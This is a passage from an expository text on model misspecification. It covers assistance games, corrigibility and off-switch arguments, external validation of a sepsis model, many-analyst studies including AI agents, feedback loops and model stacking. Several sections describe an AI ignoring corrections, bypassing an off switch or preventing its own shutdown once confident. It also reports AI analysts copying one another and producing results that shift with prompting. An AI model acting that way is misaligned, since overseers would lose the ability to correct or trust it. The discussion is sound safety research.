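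In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received a series of orders from a person. Each robot scored actions by a weighted sum of features and inferred the weights from the orders. When the person sometimes erred, a robot with the right features eventually did better than one that obeyed every order, because it learned to ignore the mistakes. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more often than one with the right features, and its performance still approached the best possible. A robot with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed every order.

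This is partly because these robots follow an order only if some set of weights makes it the best choice. Suppose the hospital's scheduling software scores patients only on how near they live and how high their risk is. Patient A scores 1 on both, patient B scores 0 on both, and patient C scores −1 on both. A nurse orders a visit to B, who lives alone. If the two weights add up to a positive number, A comes first, and if they add up to a negative number, C does. No weights put B ahead of both, so the software will treat a sensible order as a mistake. If living alone were a third feature, some weights could put B first.

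*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where a fault in the reward function leaves the person with no good strategy. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In 10 per cent of systems, a programming error flips the sign, so the system calculates $2 + 52\theta$. It then always takes the risky action, whatever the person recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5 per cent of cases, the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while all the other cases together can add at most 1.45.

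Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty system decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can recommend the safe action and press the switch when the system starts the risky one, which yields 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the system can gain slightly by avoiding situations where the switch works. Carey's worked cases all use a sign error, but he argues that a wrong prior would cause the same problem after trivial changes to the example. Further observation would not correct either fault, because the system's beliefs would not converge on the truth.

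### When the machine has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources could remove the incentive to defer. In the example with −5 listed, deferring is worth 1.34. Finding out $U$ for itself and then acting only if $U$ was positive would be worth $0.4(1) + 0.4(3) = 1.6$ to the machine. It would do better to bypass the switch and investigate, as long as investigating reduced that value by less than 0.26.

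Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a response to Russell's group by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The proposal relies on people knowing something about the machine's objective that the machine does not. But if the machine can learn it by watching them, it will eventually have no reason to defer. A machine that foresees this also has a reason to stop people from switching it off in the meantime.

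Making the uncertainty permanent does not solve the problem. If no observation could reveal the right value, the person's decision could not reveal it either, and the machine would act on its average estimate, 0.6 in the example.

How much this matters depends on what the machine ends up believing. If the right objective is on its list and it has a good model of human behaviour, it may learn to do what people want, and they lose little when it stops deferring. Arbital accepts that a prior with this result would largely solve the problem, but argues that nobody knows how to write one. If the right objective is missing from the list, the machine may become as sure of a false one as the gambler was of a false hypothesis about the coin, and would then have no doubt left to make it defer. The argument is informal and concerns very capable machines, but it does identify a weakness in the proposal,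 which protects people least once the machine is confident of the wrong objective.

### Robots that detect unexplained corrections

A machine might avoid this if it could detect that none of its objectives fits what people do. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built such a check for a robot arm with seven joints. In the noisy-choice model they used, designers usually fix $\beta$, the person's reliability, in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights in the person's objective. $\beta$ is high for a set of weights that makes the person look competent. If $\beta$ is low for every set, the person seems to be moving almost at random under all of them, and the robot's list of objectives may be missing something.

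In the first test, 12 people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing over a laptop. The robot's objectives could combine efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Feature on the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
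| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some movements, high confidence that the aim was to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, but right from all 12 |

The third case is the most worrying. Moving away from the person sometimes also meant moving away from the laptop, so the robot's explanation fit these movements well even though it was wrong.

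The researchers then adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving and the robot has to respond almost immediately. The robot compares the push, $u$, with the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, so $u$ is close to $u^*$ and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone turning the cup upright may also lower it a little, but with far more effort than lowering it that far requires, so $\hat\beta$ is low. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of the work, explains that such corrections appear irrelevant to every objective the robot has. The robot learns less from a correction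 when its features are less likely to explain that correction.

Bobu and colleagues compared the new method with one that learned fully from every push. They calibrated the new method with corrections from 12 people. Another 12 took part in the main study, correcting a cup that was too high or tilted, with and without the relevant feature available to the robot. When the feature was missing, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour ($p = 0.001$). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the method stops the robot from learning something false but can't supply the missing feature.

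The study was small, ten of the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told participants exactly what to correct. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong list of objectives from a wrong model of human choice. With a more flexible list, some objective will usually fit any single correction, so the robot would need many varied corrections to detect a problem.

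Milli and colleagues had tried a simpler check. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and tests whether weights fitted to each order alone would reproduce that order. If the weights often fail to do so, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Carey objects that such a test misses faults in how the system recognises actions. If the hospital's software records home visits and telephone calls as the same action, it could predict every order and still telephone patients whom the nurse wanted to visit.

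The two checks also lead to opposite responses. Milli's robot obeys when it can't explain its orders, while Bobu's keeps its old objective and learns little from the correction. Bobu's response may be sensible for an accidental push on a coffee cup, but ignoring an unexplained order to stop is what Russell's proposal is meant to prevent. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask what the person wants, which would be safer in that case.

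### What the replies assume

Designers can also make the list longer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about $10^{400}$ possible settings of the reward function, while a few earlier studies used around ten or fewer. But somebody still has to define the set of settings and the probability distribution over them before the game starts. Every combination of 1,329 yes-or-no features would make a list of about that length, but no entry would account for a feature that the designers had left out.

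In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model suggests possible goals in words and revises their probabilities during a conversation, instead of starting from a fixed list. This led to better behaviour in three kinds of task than methods that relied on the conversation without tracking goals explicitly. The approach works only if the language model suggests the right goal and correctly interprets what the person says.

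More recent theory still needs some of the same assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but only within a given set of $N$ possibilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a machine learns from one action depends on how it assumes the person would behave in general. A longer list of possibilities won't correct a mistake in that assumption, and it makes poor fit harder to detect, so the first two replies partly conflict.

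The remaining reply is to make deference independent of what the machine believes about people's goals. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or ignore it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference from a small set of safety values instead of learning everything people care about. It proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation when the system's learning and planning errors are small. Its guarantee that the system also benefits people assumes that they are reasonably vigilant.

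Unconditional deference has a price when people make mistakes. In the first example, always deferring costs 0.2 on average if the value really is +1 or +3, but saves 4.5 if it is −5. If $q$ is the chance that the true value is −5, deferring is worthwhile when

$$4.5q > 0.2(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above about 4.3 per cent. A machine without −5 on its list in effect sets $q$ to zero, so the designers have to make this judgement before they build it.

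## Checking assumptions against the setting where the system runs

Designers rarely find what they left off a list by rereading it. They are more likely to find it by comparing the system with something they did not choose, such as another hospital's patients or another analyst's method. The table lists four checks, roughly in the order a project can carry them out.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
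|---|---|---|
| Simulating records from the fitted model | Patterns in the real records that the model can't reproduce | Anything the records leave out |
| Testing at another site | Assumptions that held only where the developers worked | Errors common to both sites, such as the same poor label |
| Giving the same data to independent teams | Results that depend on one team's choices | Assumptions that every team makes |
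| Monitoring after release | Changes in people, records or working habits | Outcomes that nobody records |

### Simulating records from the model

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the records it learned from.

1. Pick a setting of the model's weights at random, favouring the settings that the records make most plausible.
2. Use it to simulate a complete set of records, as large as the real one.
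3. Calculate a summary of the simulated records, $T$, such as their spread or largest value.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and see where the real records' value of $T$ falls.

Analysts often report the result as

$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{sim}}) \ge T(y)\big),$$

where $y$ stands for the real records and $y^{\text{sim}}$ for simulated ones. If $p$ is close to 0 or 1, the model hardly ever produces records like the real ones in that respect.

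Suppose the hospital discharges 100 patients a week, and its model gives each of them a 20 per cent chance of returning, independently of the others. Simulated weeks then average 20 returns, with a standard deviation of 4. Fifty real weeks also average 20, but their standard deviation is 7. In simulated sets of 50 weeks, the standard deviation nearly always falls between 3.2 and 4.8, so the model is missing something that affects many patients at once. Perhaps flu is going round, or a full ward is discharging people early. This matters for planning beds, because a week with 32 or more returns would be very rare under the model but would happen about twice a year in practice.

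The analysts would have missed the problem if they had compared only averages, because fitting the model had already matched those. The check also can't reveal the patients who live alone, whatever $T$ they choose. As long as nobody records who those patients are, the file looks just as it would if everyone had the same chance of returning.

### A sepsis model at another hospital

Maghool and Ceravolo distinguish *internal validity* (whether a model behaves as it does because of its intended design) from *external validity* (whether its performance carries over to other people and places). The usual way to examine external validity is to test the finished model on data from a site that was not involved in building it.

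Epic, an American company that sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This measure is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

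*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 per cent). It caught the other 843, about one for every eight stays flagged. In only 183 of those 843 cases, doctors had not given antibiotics in good time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

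Much of the gap probably came from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. By then doctors may already suspect an infection and have ordered tests or drugs, and a model that uses those orders as inputs is partly detecting the doctors' suspicion. The researchers also used their own definition of sepsis, so the effect of changing the label is hard to separate from the effect of changing the hospital.

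Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. In October 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In giving that advice, Epic conceded that a single version will not suit every hospital, which is the portability trap described earlier. The 2021 figures come from the old version at one academic hospital, so they are little evidence of how well the new one works.

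### Many teams, one dataset

An organisation with no second site can still give its records to other analysts and see whether they reach the same result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

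The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because the two highest estimates were extremely imprecise, with the interval around 2.93 running from 0.11 to 78.66. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lie between 1.02 and 1.48. The split over significance is harder to dismiss, because anyone who had hired one of these teams at random would have had a 9 in 29 chance of being told there was no clear effect.

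Silberzahn and colleagues could not explain the spread by the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs or other analysts' ratings of their methods. The teams had adjusted for 21 combinations of other variables. One argument was about whether to adjust for a player's club and league. The data listed only his current club and league but counted red cards from his whole career, so a team that adjusted for them assumed that players rarely move.

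In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used international survey data, and 71 of them produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions in total, teams rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

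The organisers had recorded in unusual detail what each team did, expecting this to explain the differences. They tested whether 107 recorded decisions did so. Research design choices accounted for 2.6 per cent of the variation in the numerical results, and the researchers' own characteristics for at most 1.2 per cent. 95.2 per cent of the variation remained unexplained.

Choices of some kind produced nearly all of these unexplained differences, because running a team's code again on the same data should give the same result. The organisers couldn't trace the differences to the items on their list. They had more decisions to consider than the 87 cases they could compare between teams, they could include only a few combinations of decisions at a time, and they left out 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made. When they compared the teams' overall results instead of individual models,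 the unexplained share fell to 82.4 per cent. Still, the project's record of its choices did not show where the differences came from, and few projects will keep a better record.

### Were the teams answering the same question?

Critics of both studies argue that the teams disagreed partly because the question was vague. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* They report that the teams had interpreted the question differently, and that results vary only within a narrow range once the question is made precise. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses at once. It used six measures of support for social policy, from pensions to housing, and at least two measures of immigration.

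Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should state their hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in which researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both sides can be right. Some of the spread that looked like disagreement about method was uncertainty about framing, which each team had settled in its own way. A more precise question would have removed that part of the spread, but whoever wrote it would have had to choose one framing for every team.

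The organisers of such projects may also have picked topics where analysts were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) instead sampled 100 published studies and obtained at least five independent reanalyses of a claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or an unclear one, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Effect sizes were less stable, with only 34 per cent of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57 per cent within 0.20.

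All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. Findings from experiments were more robust than those from observational studies, which are more like hospital records, and findings from larger samples were no more robust than those from small ones. These figures may overstate robustness somewhat, because the reanalysts had seen the original papers and the project excluded studies whose published results it could not reproduce.

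### AI analysts

One human project of this kind, in finance, took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. Gao and Xiao (2026) followed its design in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, using 150 AI agents that analyzed ten years of trading data in about 25 hours for $1,558.

The agents' estimates differed too. For the change in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, nearly all because some agents counted shares and others counted dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, the span was at most 0.25 points. Shares and dollars are different quantities, so the agents again differed mostly in what they measured. For other hypotheses, such as the one about market efficiency, no single choice explained much of the spread.

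Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed that source of disagreement by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football records, and had another AI system audit each analysis. The auditor passed 67 per cent. Among the analyses that passed, estimates of how television news affects political views still ranged from negative to positive.

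The researchers also varied the instructions, from telling agents that the hypothesis was implausible to encouraging them to hunt for results that supported it. Between these extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore rerun the analysis until they get a respectable-looking report that gives it. The audit gives only partial protection. It rejected 57 per cent of the analyses by the most strongly encouraged agents, but support still varied with the instructions among the analyses that passed. The auditor was also the same model as one of the four analysts, so it may miss mistakes that it would have made itself.

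Even without such pressure, one analysis is weak evidence. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that runs with identical settings could give different results, and it recommends many runs with models from at least two companies. It tested programs written in a single attempt, so agents that can revise their work may behave differently. Recording the agents' choices has the same weakness here as in the immigration study. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered were missing from their fixed list of categories, including one that changed a conclusion.

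Gao and Xiao propose a more systematic use of agents. One agent lists the defensible choices in a published study, another rejects the invalid ones before anyone sees a result, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the work. They applied this to ten studies from a management journal. In one study, every valid combination gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30 per cent were also statistically significant. Five of the ten papers described their results as robust in ways that their own data did not support. The papers mostly did not mention the choices most able to overturn their conclusions. An organisation could run such a test on its own model for tens of dollars, though the agents would vary only the choices that the first agent listed.

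### Agreement can come from a shared assumption

If independent teams do agree, their agreement shows that the result survives the choices they made differently. It is no test of the choices they made alike. Let $\theta$ be the true answer, $s$ an error that all the teams share, and $e_i$ the error that belongs to team $i$ alone. The difference between the answers of teams $i$ and $j$ is

$$(\theta + s + e_i) - (\theta + s + e_j) = e_i - e_j.$$

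The shared error $s$ cancels when the teams compare their answers, so they can't detect it that way. Averaging the answers of many teams reduces their separate errors but leaves $s$ unchanged, just as the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong curve.

In the football study, every team relied on the same two people's ratings of skin tone from photographs. There were no photographs of 467 players, who tended to be newcomers or to have just moved up from a lower league. The data could also show only an association. Even if all 29 teams had reported exactly 1.31, the cause could have been biased refereeing or a difference in how the players behaved. By the end, 78 per cent of the analysts agreed that the effect was positive and its cause unknown.

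AI analysts may share more assumptions than people do. Gao and Xiao's agents explored fewer methods than the human teams had, and the methods they used most differed between model families. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the spread of the agents' results. The spread shrank sharply only after the agents read the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. In trial runs before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some had found and copied other agents' work. An organisation that sees 150 matching reports therefore needs to know whether the agents could read each other's work.

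A hospital can look for shared errors by giving the teams different data sources. A team that uses discharge records may count a patient who went to another hospital as doing well, but a team that telephones former patients would find the error.

### When a model chooses its own evidence

Comparing a model with new records is a weaker test if the model influenced which records exist. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Speech recognition that fails for people with foreign accents may drive them away, leaving the company with recordings mostly from users it already serves well. Its average accuracy may then rise even as the product gets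 worse for everyone else.

Suppose a lender believes that 30 per cent of applicants with no credit history would default, when the true figure is 10 per cent. It earns 10 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 40 on a default. It calculates the value of a loan as

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 40 = -5,$$

so it refuses them all. The true value is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40 = +5$. But refused applicants leave no record of repayment, so the lender's experience never contradicts its belief. The opposite mistake would correct itself. If the lender believed 10 per cent and the truth were 30, it would make the loans and soon see the defaults.

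Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As Formenti explains, a player's belief only has to match the feedback that follows from the action the player actually takes:

$$P_{\text{belief}}(\text{feedback} \mid \text{action taken}) = P_{\text{true}}(\text{feedback} \mid \text{action taken}).$$

The belief can be completely wrong about what other actions would lead to. Formenti quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1937 that an equilibrium may last "only because some people have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans.

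Formenti studies players who suspect that all their models are wrong, and proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of behaviour that can persist in equilibrium. Greater caution has no such reliable effect. In earlier theories, greater aversion to uncertainty could enlarge this set under certain conditions, but Formenti shows by a counterexample that this can fail when players also fear misspecification. The theory concerns long-run play in large populations, so the lender example uses only its definition. But the result about feedback suggests paying for some evidence that following the model would not produce, as a practical remedy.

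The lender could make 100 loans to applicants chosen at random from those it would otherwise refuse. It would expect 30 defaults and a loss of 500. If the true default rate is 10 per cent, it would see only about 10 defaults, a difference far too large to be luck, and would earn 500 on average.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this problem with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Each colour stands for a district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes future patrols in that district more likely.

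Suppose two districts have the same rate of crime and start with one ball each. The share of patrols in each district eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, depending on early luck. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, almost all patrols eventually go there. A rate of 11 per cent against 10 would justify sending about 52 per cent of patrols to the district with more crime, but in the urn model that share moves closer to 100 per cent as more days of data are added.

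The remedy is to count discoveries less often in the district that gets more patrols. Let $p$ be the chance of patrolling district A, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of discovering a crime during a patrol in each district. If the police add a ball for a discovery in A only with probability $1-p$, and for one in B only with probability $p$, the expected additions are

$$p\,\lambda_A(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p.$$

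The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same in both, so the balls accumulate in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$, whatever the police did before. Crime reports from residents also help, because they don't require a patrol nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it without a correction like this one.

The urn model is simplified, since real police forces don't allocate patrols by a single draw, but it shows that the loop can arise without any prejudice in the starting data. The correction assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a crime wherever they patrol. If they search people more readily in district A, $\lambda_A$ measures their habits as well as crime, and the corrected system will reproduce those habits.

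### Monitoring after release

Checks before release use old data, while patients, staff and recording habits keep changing. Maghool and Ceravolo rank checks by rigour, from simple test scores to continuous monitoring of systems in use. Monitoring checks the system in its real setting, but it takes time and depends on what the organisation records.

Suppose the hospital's model gives each of 400 patients a month a 20 per cent chance of returning. If the model is right and patients return independently, about 80 will come back, with a standard deviation of 8. The analysts could investigate whenever the number falls outside 64 to 96. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 5 per cent of months, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46 per cent ($1-0.95^{12}$). If the true rate rose to 22 per cent, the number would exceed 96 in only about 15 per cent of months.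 The rise would be much clearer over a whole year, with about 1,056 returns instead of 960, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations. The hospital therefore needs both a monthly check for sudden changes and a running total for slow ones. It also has to decide beforehand who will act on a warning, as with the signposts in assumption-based planning.

An alarm does not show what caused it. Suppose the nurses visit patients with a 40 per cent risk, and the visits halve it. The records will show 20 per cent returning, so the model will appear to have overestimated the risk, though it was right about what would have happened without a visit. If the analysts retrain it on these records, it will give similar patients lower scores, and the nurses may stop visiting the people they were helping. Pagan and colleagues describe the opposite effect in lending, where a high risk score leads to a higher interest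 rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The prediction then looks more accurate than it was. In both cases, the analysts need to record the decision along with the outcome, and some decisions need to be partly random so that the analysts can compare similar people who were treated differently.

Monitoring returns also cannot show whether returns were the right thing to predict. To check that, the hospital could phone 20 patients a month, chosen at random from those the nurses did not visit, and ask how they are managing at home. After a year it would have up to 240 answers. If 24 of 240 patients had needed help, the hospital could estimate that about 10 per cent of all the patients it did not visit had needed help, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

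## Deciding when every listed model may be wrong

The hospital has to send its nurses somewhere tomorrow, even if its analysts have not finished checking their models and trust none of them completely. Suppose they can't choose between the weighted sum and the decision tree. One way to use both is *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each model's prediction by the probability that the model is true:

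$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\,p(M_k \mid y).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the unknown outcome, $y$ denotes the records, and $M_1$ to $M_K$ are the listed models. For a patient with three earlier admissions, the weighted sum might predict a 15 per cent chance of returning and the tree 25 per cent. If the records make the tree four times as probable as the weighted sum, the tree gets a weight of 0.8 and the weighted sum 0.2, so the average is 23 per cent. But the weights always add up to 1, so the method assigns no probability to both models being wrong.

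### Weighting models by how well they predict

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, start from three cases that the statisticians Bernardo and Smith distinguished.

- *Closed*: one of the listed models is true, but the analysts don't know which.
- *Complete*: the analysts have a model they believe, but leave it off the list because it is too slow to run or too hard to explain.
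- *Open*: the analysts know that the true model is not on the list, and they lack the time, knowledge or computing power to write it down.

Averaging suits the closed case, but in the other two it eventually gives nearly all the weight to the closest model, much as Berk's theorem would suggest. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4. Their eight models were the same curve centred on each whole number from 1 to 8. After 100 observations with an average of 3.4, the model centred on 3 is about 22,000 times as probable as the one centred on 4, although the true centre lies between them.

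They recommend *stacking*, which chooses the weights for the accuracy of the combined prediction.

1. Leave out one record, fit every model to the rest, and note how probable each model makes the missing outcome.
2. Do the same for every other record.
3. Find the weights $w_k$, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined predictions of the missing outcomes as good as possible:

$$\max_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k),$$

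where $y_{-i}$ means all the records except the $i$th. With plenty of data, stacking gives the model centred on 3 roughly 60 per cent of the weight and the one centred on 4 nearly all the rest. The result is still slightly too spread out, because no mixture of the eight curves reproduces the true one.

Averaging also depends on how analysts draw up the list of models. After 15 observations with a mean of 3.4, the model centred on 3 is only about 4.5 times as probable as the one centred on 4, so listing the second model five times would give its copies more total weight than the first. Adding copies doesn't change stacked predictions. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues with 15 models, each using only one of 15 relevant inputs, stacking predicted better than the alternatives at almost every sample size. However, stacking can be unstable when there are few records.

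The theory behind stacking is weakest in the open case. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for choosing models by how well they predict left-out records, but says stacking is not strictly the Bayesian choice in the open case, where nobody can specify the distribution needed to prove convergence. Stacking also judges every model by the recorded outcome, so it could help the hospital predict returns better without helping it learn who needs a nurse.

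### The chance that an argument is flawed

For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past outcomes to leave out and predict. People rely on an argument instead, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a catastrophe $X$ in two:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

$A$ means that the argument is sound, and $\neg A$ that it is not. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. That figure is $P(X \mid A)$, because whoever calculated it took the argument for granted. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if there is one, then

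$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Doubt about the argument could in principle lower an estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. If the report had put the risk at 10 per cent, the same flaw would hardly change the total.

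The chance of a flaw is the easier of the two new numbers to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That is probably a minimum for serious flaws, since journals retract only papers whose mistakes somebody notices. Another study found errors, mostly in rounding and copying, in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. None of these papers was a risk assessment, so the figures are only a rough guide to the chance that a risk assessment is flawed.

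Analysts can also estimate the chance that an argument is wrong by asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are right. One study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of it creating a substance able to convert the whole Earth was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the estimated risk.

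Two researchers found a gap in the case for the collider's safety after it had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But nobody would be around to notice if it had not, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk from accelerators was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. A safety argument can be flawed even when the risk is low, so the formula also needs $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed.

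That number is much harder to find. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to draw probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and that they have no alternative when they must make a choice. Another approach is to calculate how low $P(X \mid \neg A)$ would have to be, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, out of 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. The risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it was.

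A smaller number from the same argument would not help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that the Geneva collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but the chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than the figure itself. A second, independent argument would help. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the first example falls to about two in a billion. This works only if the arguments don't share a mistaken assumption.

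### Penalising distance from the listed models

Ord and colleagues ask for a probability that the whole argument is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead propose a rule for making choices that does not need one. The decision-maker lists a set $Q$ of models that have some scientific reason behind them, and also considers every other probability distribution $p$, with no reason needed. The value of an action $f$ is

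$$V(f) = \min_p \Big\{ E_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D(p\,\|\,q) \Big\},$$

where $u(f)$ is how good the result is, $E_p$ is the average under $p$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The rule judges the action by the least favourable distribution, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance between that distribution and the nearest listed model. The number $\lambda$ measures confidence in the list. If it is very large, distributions off the list hardly matter, and the decision-maker prepares only for the worst of the listed models.

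With a single listed model $q$, the rule simplifies to

$$V(f) = -\lambda \ln E_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big].$$

Suppose that, according to the model, a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 otherwise. Its average is 8.9, and the alternative is a sure 8. For $\lambda = 100$, the gamble is worth

$$-100 \ln\big(0.99\,e^{-0.1} + 0.01\,e^{1}\big) \approx 8.02.$$

| Confidence, $\lambda$ | Least favourable chance of losing | Average at that chance | Penalty | Value | Choice |
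|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1% | 8.90 | 0 | 8.90 | Gamble |
| 100 | 2.9% | 6.76 | 1.26 | 8.02 | Gamble |
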